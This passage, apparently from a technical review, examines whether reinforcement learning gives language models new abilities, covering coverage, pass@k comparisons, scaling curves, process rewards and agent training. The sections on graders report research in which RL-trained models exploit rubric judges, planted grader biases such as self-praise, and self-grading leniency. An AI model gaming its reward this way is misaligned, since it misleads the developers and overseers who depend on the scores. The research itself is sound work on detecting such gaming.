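Foster and colleagues also show that exploring one step at a time can be much more efficient, under further assumptions about how the value of a partial answer depends on the features. In the example with 20 even choices, each sampled solution has about a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, while a search that could judge each choice separately would have a one-in-two chance on each of the 20 choices. A toy result based on sampling whole solutions may therefore not apply to a frontier recipe that explores in smaller steps.

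Coverage comes from pretraining, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse how. For a reference distribution π of good responses, they define the coverage profile of a model π̂ as

Cov_N = the probability, when y is drawn from π, that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Suppose that half of the good responses are ten times rarer under the model than under the reference, and the other half are 10,000 times rarer. At N = 100, the profile is 0.5, so about 100 samples would mostly miss the rarer half of the good responses. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best one. They don't claim this for GRPO, though they note that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

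They also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, provided the training data already contain good answers with reasonable probability. But in their graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. A developer who picks the base model with the lowest pretraining loss may therefore not get the one with the most good answers for RL to find.

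The coverage profile of an ordinary language model depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data, so evaluators can't calculate it and have to estimate it by sampling.

### What a finite sample can rule out

A language model can in principle produce any text, because it gives every token a probability above zero. The claim that RL stays within what the base model could produce is therefore trivially true. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical measure, empirical support, which is the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a stated number of attempts.

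They analyse an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor w and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the base model is correct with probability c, the updated model is correct with probability

wc / (1 − c + wc).

When c is one in a million and w is a million, this is about one half. The correct responses keep the same proportions relative to one another, so formally nothing new has appeared. But a user would see the model go from practically never solving the problem to solving it about half the time. The same run can fairly be described as RL only reweighting existing answers or as RL making an unsolvable problem solvable.

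A test can easily miss successes this rare. After n failures in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures rule out only success rates above about 1 in 2,700. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million failures.

A developer's training run may include many more attempts than an evaluator's test. Suppose a model succeeds at using a dangerous skill once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,024 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a success, while a training run with 5.7 million attempts at tasks where the skill could appear would produce about 57. Both toy experimenters and evaluators should compare their sampling budgets with that of the training run before concluding from zero successes that the model lacks the skill.

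### The dispute over real models

The best-known evidence that RL-trained models solve only problems their base models can already solve, given enough attempts, comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

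The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves for up to 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

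| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, the full run attempted each training problem about 230 times. In the test, the base model had 256 attempts per problem. RL therefore had little chance of producing a success on any problem that the base model failed in the test, unless practice on other problems helped. The pass@256 figures show that any such help didn't outweigh the losses, but they can't show what would have happened with thousands of attempts per problem.

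Longer runs in this experiment also repeated the same 2,000 problems more times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, which suggests that much of the later improvement was specific to the training set. A frontier developer who adds new problems as training continues might see a different trend.

The test can detect when a model's range has grown. A model of the same size trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, which makes their negative result for RL more convincing. But part of their evidence for the broader claim, that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained model, is an analysis of how likely the base model was to write 16 RL-generated answers to each of two problems, which is too small a sample to support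 a claim about all reasoning paths.

The main counterexample is ProRL, in which Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks. They reported gains on tasks the base model had never solved. Khatri and colleagues, in their comparison, put the run at roughly 2,100 steps. The training also included measures to keep the model's answers varied, such as periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift.

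Wu and colleagues retested ProRL and its base model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The base model often gave a usable answer in the wrong format, such as a fraction in another notation or digits without the required spaces. The researchers clarified the prompts and made the answer checker more flexible. The table shows the percentage of questions solved after these changes.

| Task | One attempt: base | One attempt: ProRL | Largest budget | Base at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
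|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Box-moving plans | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Patterns in rows of digits | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

On the dice task, the base model solved nothing with up to four attempts per question but everything with 8,192. On graph colouring, ProRL usually succeeded on its first attempt, while the base model still missed about a tenth of the questions after 4,096. Most of the gain on this task was still in reliability, since the base model could solve the other nine tenths within that budget. The box-moving and digit tasks are better evidence that training widened the range of questions the model could solve, because ProRL kept a clear lead at the largest budget. Wu and colleagues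 suggest that RL may have helped the model coordinate partly reliable skills, or may just have improved its format-following by more than their corrections accounted for.

Across all the benchmarks in the overall count, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model had missed and missed 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports Yuan and colleagues' argument that the choice of test problems matters. But losses also exceeded gains outside mathematics, by 113 to 39.

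Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then nearly half the time, one of two tests of that size on the same model will include a success and the other won't. Chance should affect gains and losses about equally, so it can't explain why losses were more than three times as common. But any particular "new" question is doubtful until a second sample from the base model also fails to solve it.

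Guessing is a more serious problem because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 93.3 percent of the 2024 AIME questions at k = 8,192, compared with 83.3 percent for ProRL, but this is therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The base model may lead partly because its wrong methods are more varied.

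Yue and colleagues tried to check for this by reading solutions. They first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as easy to guess. They then looked at the hardest remaining problems that each model answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for five of six for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four of six for the RL-trained model. The base model wasn't only guessing, but the numbers are small. Wu and colleagues mention research that counts an answer only if its reasoning is correct, and RL looks more beneficial under that measure.

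Programming tests give cleaner evidence because a random program almost never passes them, so a drop in the number of problems solved is harder to explain by guessing. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the first version of ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21 at k = 2,048.

Longer training can also increase the losses. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps. Between step 30 and step 300, its gains on a set of olympiad problems fell from 13 to 5, while its losses rose from 22 to 61. Extra steps therefore don't reliably widen a model's range, although Du and colleagues' extended run shows that an apparent plateau can come from the training schedule. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems can take a model beyond its base. This would make sense if success on easier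 problems raised p on harder ones before the run reached them.

The results support Yue and colleagues on ordinary mathematics and programming with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They don't support a general limit, because a few of ProRL's gains remained after the format corrections and with a large sampling budget. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL could eventually outperform its base model, and they recommend further scaling and training with repeated feedback from an environment.

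### What scaling curves predict

If RL followed simple laws as compute increased, small runs might tell us what large ones would do. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) looking for such laws. They fitted this curve to the model's average success rate on problems held out from training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the training compute, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted rate is 0.45 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.573 after 50,000 and 0.586 after 100,000. Doubling an already long run therefore adds little.

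A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted performance at 100,000. For a larger model called Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted performance at 45,000. These forecasts are impressive, but they extend each run by a factor of two or three, with the same model and training data. A forecast from a toy run would have to extend across many orders of magnitude and hold after changes to the model, data and tasks.

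Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings in long ones. A plateau in a small experiment may therefore reflect its numerical precision or algorithm rather than a limit of the base model.

The curves predict average reward but don't show whether new features or skills have appeared. If RL taught the model to solve ten of the 1,000 held-out problems for the first time, the average would rise by at most one percentage point. Slightly better reliability on hundreds of familiar problems could produce the same rise, and the curve could be smooth in either case.

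A developer could tell them apart by measuring pass@k on individual problems at several checkpoints, along with the base model's success rate. A curve for a planted skill would be even more useful, because the average over ordinary problems could rise smoothly while the planted skill stayed at zero and then appeared late. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues the work on scaling by studying how best to increase the compute that RL spends on sampling, which affects how many rare successes a run can find.

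Model size matters at least as much as run length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the larger Scout model matched and then surpassed Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. One possible reason is that larger models find rare solutions more often. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, the small run of 128,000 attempts would produce about 13 successes instead of probably none.

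This would make a toy failure a poor guide to a frontier run, but it wouldn't show that RL creates more new abilities in large models, because the larger base model would also do better with repeated sampling. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two RL-trained models with 14 billion parameters still solved about 99 percent of the questions their base models had solved. Questions the base models hadn't solved made up less than 1 percent of the RL-trained models' successes. However, the base models had already solved most of the questions, which left little room for new successes.

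### RL compute at the frontier

Public figures for frontier RL are sparse and hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero with RL, equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures show fast growth from a low base, but they don't include the number of attempts the models made.

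GPU-hours are a poor measure of the number of attempts. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, but with newer processors and a much smaller model, so it could probably make more attempts. If a model needs ten times as much compute per token and writes answers ten times as long, the same compute produces a hundredth as many attempts. A frontier run may therefore make fewer attempts at each task than a toy run does, and need a higher p to succeed.

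Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write thousands of tokens and receive at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each token of pretraining text supplied one bit, 10,000 tokens would supply 10,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from an RL attempt of the same length.

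Rare successes make this worse. The average information in a pass-or-fail result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An attempt that either succeeds or fails provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success, p, is one half. When p is one in a million, the average is only about 0.00002 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. At that rate, all 128,000 attempts in the small run would together provide fewer than 3 bits on average.

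The argument doesn't establish that RL can only choose among abilities that pretraining has already built. The random table of 100 digits described earlier contains about 332 bits. In principle, 332 evenly balanced pass/fail results could supply that much, and one of Khatri and colleagues' standard batches contains more than twice that many results. Real algorithms use the information far less efficiently, but a run with millions of attempts leaves room for a lot of waste. Low information limits how much RL can teach from rewards alone, but a new skill may need few bits if the model already knows most of what it involves.

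In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A version of the essay titled *How well does RL scale* extends the estimate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, which other estimates equate to about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, an equal step would take about a million times as much RL compute.

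The information argument can't explain this shallow slope by itself. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, it would need 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, but multiplying its compute by 100 would still improve the score as much as it does in pretraining. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued, which could happen if developers kept moving to longer tasks, each with a single result at the end.

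Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The first point matters more here, because a few published charts can't support a precise exponent across a million-fold increase. The second is about whether capable models will stay expensive to use, not whether RL made them capable. Khatri and colleagues' result with Scout is another reason for caution, because how much RL compute helps depends on the model being trained.

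### Why frontier scores don't settle the question

A frontier model may solve a very hard problem without RL having created anything new. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, unanswered questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If the solutions are new, the model can't simply have copied them from its training data, but we can't tell from the score whether the ability came from pretraining, mid-training, RL, tools or a large amount of computing during the test.

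To isolate RL's contribution, the base model must be tested on the same problems, with the same tools and a comparable budget. Giving both models the same number of attempts may be unfair, because RL can change how much a model writes. Wu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens after RL. Matching total tokens would therefore give the base model about 3.5 attempts for each attempt by the RL-trained model.

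Even a base-model score of 0 out of 68 would prove little if it came from a single round of attempts. If the two models were equally capable, so that each solution was equally likely to come from either, both solutions would come from the RL-trained model about one time in four. Repeated sampling would help, but ruling out a base-model success rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts per problem, or about 2 million across the 68 problems. Each attempt might be long and expensive, and someone would have to check any proof that looked promising.

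A strong base-model result would be easier to interpret. If the base model solved the same two problems within a feasible budget, RL couldn't have been necessary to solve them, though it might have made the solutions much easier to obtain. If the base model failed even with a large budget, RL would have made the solutions practical to obtain, but we still wouldn't know whether it had built a new feature or raised the probability of a long sequence of steps the base model could already take.

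## Process rewards compared with final-answer rewards

A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that goes wrong at the last step and one that goes wrong at the first. Most of the planted-skill experiments described so far used this kind of reward. Frontier developers can also reward individual steps. If that changes what RL can build, a toy run that rewards only the final answer could mislead us even if it matched a frontier run in every other way.

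*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between final-answer rewards and step rewards. Final-answer rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Step rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly.

Uesato and colleagues compared process rewards with final-answer rewards on mathematics word problems in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) released PRM800K, a set of step-level labels, and showed that feedback on steps can improve mathematical reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite both papers for the still-relevant concern that rewarding only the final answer can hide invalid reasoning.

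### How GRPO treats a feature of an attempt

Abdulsalam and colleagues derive how GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward affects any yes-or-no property of an attempt, such as whether it contains a particular macro. They call this property a feature, although it describes the text the model writes, not its activations.

Suppose the model makes G attempts at a problem and n of them succeed. The average reward is n/G, and the spread (standard deviation) of the rewards is √(n(G−n))/G. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the spread, so each success counts A⁺ and each failure counts A⁻:

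A⁺ = √((G−n)/n), A⁻ = −√(n/(G−n))

If the feature appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures, the total push on it is proportional to k⁺A⁺ + k⁻A⁻, which rearranges to

√(n(G−n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n)).

The part in brackets is the share of successes that contain the feature minus the share of failures that do. GRPO therefore makes a feature more common if it appears in a larger share of successes than of failures on the same problem.

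For example, suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, so the square root is about 6.93. If the feature appears in three successes and three failures, the shares are 3/4 and 3/12, and the push is about +3.5. If it appears in two successes and nine failures, the shares are 1/2 and 3/4, and the push is about −1.7. In the second case, rejection fine-tuning would copy the feature from the two successes, which helps explain why it kept so many invalid shortcuts in the rewriting game.

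The difference depends on the number of attempts being limited. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would move the model in the same direction as RL. This fits the strong start of rejection fine-tuning in their experiments.

The derivation ignores GRPO's limits on each update and its penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it gives the direction of the push better than its size. It also captures only correlation. Abdulsalam and colleagues used groups of four, which are so small that a useless habit can easily get a push by chance. If one attempt in four succeeds, and the habit appears in that attempt and one failure, the push is about +1.2. These chance pushes should roughly cancel out over many groups if the habit has no real connection to success.

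GRPO can discourage a correct step through the same arithmetic. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed by a familiar method, and one of the 12 failed attempts takes a rare and promising step but then makes a mistake. The push on the rare step is 6.93 × (0 − 1/12), or about −0.6, so GRPO makes that step even rarer.

### What changes when steps earn credit

The calculation can be extended to any reward given to a whole attempt. If k attempts contain the feature and earn an average of r_F, while the whole group has an average of r̄ and a spread of σ, the push is

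k (r_F − r̄) / σ.

With pass-or-fail rewards, this gives the same result as the formula above.

Now suppose a problem needs five steps and all 16 attempts fail. Twelve of them get two steps right, and four get three right because they include a rare but necessary step. The reward is 0.2 for a correct answer plus 0.8 times the share of correct steps, so the twelve earn 0.32 each and the four earn 0.48 each. The average is 0.36, the spread is about 0.069, and the push on the rare step is about +6.9. A final-answer reward would give it no push. Once the step is common, the model is more likely to complete a whole solution. Rewarding correct steps can therefore make a combination of steps reachable even if the base model never produced it.

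GRPO would reinforce the rare step just as strongly if it earned an extra 0.001 instead of 0.16, as long as nothing else in the group affected the reward. This is because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which removes the difference in scale (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). When all the attempts fail, or all succeed, a small difference in the grader's scores can therefore determine the whole update. That difference may come from a correct step, but it may also come from a confident tone.

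Some process rewards give no credit to failed attempts. The table shows what two attempts at a five-step problem would earn under four rules.

| Reward rule | Wrong answer, three steps right | Right answer, four steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 1 |
| Partial credit: 0.2 for the answer, 0.8 for the share of correct steps | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Strict: 1 if the answer and every step are right | 0 | 0 |
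| Gated: 0.2 for a right answer, plus 0.8 if every step is also right | 0 | 0.2 |

Only partial credit can reinforce a good step in an attempt that fails. The strict and gated rules change which correct answers the model learns from. Qu's string experiments checked every step, but because they used a strict rule, they gave the model no more help in reaching its first success than a final-answer reward would have.

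### Experiments that varied the reward

Zhang and colleagues also compared final-answer, partial-credit and strict rewards in their word-problem experiments, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Checking the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 percent on harder problems with 15 to 20 operations. Among the partial-credit rules, the one in the table gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning. The strict reward also improved results substantially.

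The strict reward gives failed attempts nothing, so its success suggests that much of the benefit came from rejecting bad reasoning. The model could already solve some problems in the training range, so it didn't need partial credit to get started. The test also counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which is what the process rewards rewarded, so some of the gain may come from problems where the model already reached the right answer but with a faulty step. The result is good evidence that process rewards make reasoning more valid, but weaker evidence that they let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

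The gated rule comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on stories about people who lend, sell, break and exchange objects. For some questions, the model has to say who has an object at a certain point. For others, it has to work backwards to find a hidden event. For instance, if one person breaks a chess piece and in the next visible event someone else repairs their own broken chess piece, the missing event might be an exchange.

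Zhu and colleagues varied how much of the reward depended on correct steps. When none of it did, RL made the model worse at finding hidden events. Giving the steps a weight of 0.2 prevented this decline. Performance on questions about who has an object improved most with a weight of 0.8.

Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, but only 4 of them do so with valid steps. With a weight of 0.8, the sound solutions receive a reward of 1, the unsound ones 0.2 and the failures 0, for an average of 0.3. GRPO discourages the unsound solutions because 0.2 is below the average. A final-answer reward would encourage them as strongly as the sound ones. However, the test again required correct steps. Zhu and colleagues also didn't repeat the training with other random seeds, so the exact weights are uncertain.

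Partial credit made little difference in Fu and Liu (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. In one task, a model turns commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions, here JUMP JUMP LTURN. One reward required an exact match, while the other gave credit for using the right actions and arranging them in the right pattern. The largest gap was on a test of longer commands, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.4 percent with partial credit and 18.5 percent without it. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower with partial credit (21.8 percent) than without it (22.7 percent). Both models had supervised training first, because RL was unstable without it, so they presumably had some successes to learn from under either reward.

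Fu and Liu's partial-credit rule also has a loophole. The credit for actions ignores their order, and the credit for the pattern ignores which action is which. LTURN LTURN JUMP has the right two actions and the right pattern (one action twice, then another), so under these rules it would seem to earn full credit for the command above, even though it is wrong. There is no sign in the accuracy figures that the models exploited this much, but it shows how easily a sensible-looking step reward can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

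Partial credit should matter most when a model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied that situation with a different kind of step reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded with ordinary RL.

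They then tried VinePPO, which finishes the solution several times from just before each step and several times from just after it, and scores the step by the change in success rate. Since every continuation failed, every step scored zero and the model still learned nothing. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried a related method in which a stronger model finishes the solutions. This gave 50 to 60 percent of the steps a nonzero score, but the model being trained began to repeat characters and still solved no problems. They suspect that the stronger model's behaviour was too different for its scores to be useful.

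Adding an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem with final-answer rewards alone. Other easy graphs didn't help. With only two branches per graph, for example, the model often learned to check two branches and then guess.

Step scores based on later success therefore don't help when success is too rare. A grader with access to the correct next node could have given credit from the start, but Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test one. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of training problems determined whether RL worked.

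*Composition-RL* (2026) gets some of the benefit of a process reward in larger models through its choice of training problems. It combines two problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. The model is rewarded only for the final answer, but it usually has to get the first answer right to reach it. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent after training with these pairs and 40 percent after ordinary RL. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 and 58 percent, respectively. The paper suggests that the pairs act as implicit step supervision, but also considers that they may teach the model to recombine skills. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

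### Graders that can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues could check steps with a program because they had generated the correct solutions. Many frontier tasks have no such program, so developers use another model as the grader, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased, badly calibrated and exploitable, and looks for a way to use them in GRPO without losing the reliability of an answer checker.

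For tasks such as medical advice or creative writing, developers may use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets only the first and last criteria, it earns 4/6, or about 0.67. If the judge wrongly decides that the answer also meets the second, the reward rises to 1.

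*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this kind of error by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise well above the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and even an accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an RL-trained model beat its base model when strong judges used the rubric but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric left out qualities such as conciseness and factual precision.

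With a self-verification reward, where the model grades its own attempts, the reward may rise only because the model has become more lenient. This can happen if the grader is the model being trained, because each update can change the grading as well as the answers. None of the experiments in this section tested such a reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known preference in the grader. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, which was certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one for healthcare. In six of the eight runs, the feature spread through the model's answers while the rubric score fell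 or stopped rising. On a healthcare test, RL without a planted preference raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but RL with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

How soon a feature spread seems to depend on how often it accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following data, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, which took hold around step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which took until about step 478. This fits the GRPO derivation. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, so the reward for quality and the bonus both reinforce it. The pattern comes from only six runs, though, and the features differed in other ways.

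RL didn't have to create these features. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for them, it used the favoured words every time, praised itself 95 percent of the time and produced the fixed layout 66 percent of the time. The bonus elicited these unwanted behaviours, making them appear without a request. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature didn't spread in two runs because it was too rare for the model to discover that it earned the bonus.

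### The likely direction of error

Experiments that reward only complete solutions probably underestimate what RL can teach a model that gets some steps right but never finishes. The two Qwen models had learned both F and G but never combined them. Rewarding each correct intermediate string might have reinforced correct early steps until the models produced complete solutions.

Partial credit might teach a missing primitive if the model can guess the result of a step. G changes one digit, so a model that didn't know the rule and replaced that digit at random would be right about one time in ten. A step grader would reward the lucky guess even if the rest of the solution was wrong. The models that knew only F may never have tried changing a digit, and then partial credit wouldn't have helped them either. But their scores of zero don't show that RL with step rewards can't teach a missing primitive.

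Toy experiments with an exact answer checker also provide little evidence about the habits that a biased grader can make more common. The rewriting game had no learned grader whose biases the model could exploit, so the low rate of invalid shortcuts there doesn't show that they would stay rare with one.

However, final-answer experiments could overestimate how readily RL produces new procedures. A macro skips steps, and some graders penalise that. For example, Zhu and colleagues' check for questions about who has an object requires exactly the states in the reference solution. Under the partial-credit rule in the table, a correct solution that skipped one of five reference steps would score 0.84, and the full version would score 1. GRPO would then favour the full version whenever it fitted within the output limit. Macros might have stayed rare in the rewriting game under such a grader, although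 one that checked only whether each step was valid would have allowed them.

The underestimate is the more worrying error for safety evaluators. If a toy model never succeeds under a final-answer reward, evaluators might conclude that a frontier model with a similar gap is safe to train further, even though rewarding individual steps could close the gap.

No experiment described here shows how large this error is. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues varied the reward in models whose pretraining data they knew completely, but those models had already learned the basic steps, and both groups measured only behaviour. Wang and colleagues planted a preference in the reward, not a new feature in the model. None of the three groups tested whether an internal feature known to be absent before RL appears under a process reward but not under a final-answer reward. A first test with planted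 skills would take fairly little compute, since Qu's models are small and the runs were short. Repeating the runs that stayed at zero, but with credit for each correct string, would show whether the reward had kept them at zero.

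## Tool use, long tasks and variety of environments

In most of the experiments so far, the model writes one answer and a grader scores it. Frontier developers also train models as agents, which take an action, receive the result and act again. A coding task in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) starts with a real bug report from a software project. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops on its own, and its reward depends on whether the software passes its tests.

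An attempt at a long tool-use task takes many turns, and much of the text in it comes from tools. The reward arrives only at the end, and one training run mixes thousands of environments. Some of these differences from toy experiments make it easier for RL to create something new, while others make it harder or just make familiar skills look new.

### Information from tools

In a single-answer task, a model can use only the prompt and what its weights contain, but a tool can supply information missing from both. Qu's models that knew only F never solved problems that also needed G. With a search tool and a web page explaining G, the same models might have read the rule and applied it, which would have given GRPO a success to reinforce.

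Let a_t be what the model writes at turn t, o_t the tool's reply, and h_t everything before that turn. The probability of the whole attempt is the product, over all turns, of

π(a_t | h_t) × P(o_t | h_t, a_t).

Training changes π, the model's choices, but not P, which describes how the tool responds. The update therefore makes the model's words in successful attempts more likely, but doesn't train on the tool's words. An agent that earns rewards by looking up the rule G mainly learns to look things up. It can still learn G indirectly if it repeats the rule in its reasoning and later begins to write it without looking, but it can earn the reward without doing this while the page remains available.

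An experimenter would have to remove the tool and compare the model with its base model to find out whether RL had taught it G itself. Tools can also ruin a planted experiment, because a fact that was certainly absent from pretraining becomes available if the model can find it online during RL.

### Long attempts with one reward

If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q⁵⁰. This is 0.5 percent when q is 0.9 and 61 percent when q is 0.99. A model that only becomes more reliable at steps it already knows can therefore go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, so long tasks can make amplification look like a new ability.

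Checking for mistakes can have an even larger effect. If an agent with a q of 0.9 notices every failed step and can try each step up to three times, each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the whole task with probability 0.95. Real agents miss some failures and repeat some mistakes, but a general habit of checking could still produce a very large gain.

The delayed reward makes a new step harder to learn. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL updates that each use 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts. The attempts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while those in the rewriting game are limited to 256. A macro could decide whether an attempt at the game succeeded, but a useful new step in a long attempt may barely change the outcome.

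Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent and half of the attempts contain it. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 40,000 attempts. Xiaomi's run would make that many in two updates if the step were relevant to every task, while a small run with 128 attempts per update would need more than 300 updates. Large batches may therefore let RL learn from small advantages that noise would hide in a toy run. Xiaomi also used a grader that compares the attempts at each task, so successful attempts can receive different amounts of credit.

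### The tasks that developers choose

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 agent tasks, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists about 320,000. DeepSeek's list includes 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. The agent filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and proposed a task along with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder. One task is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price.

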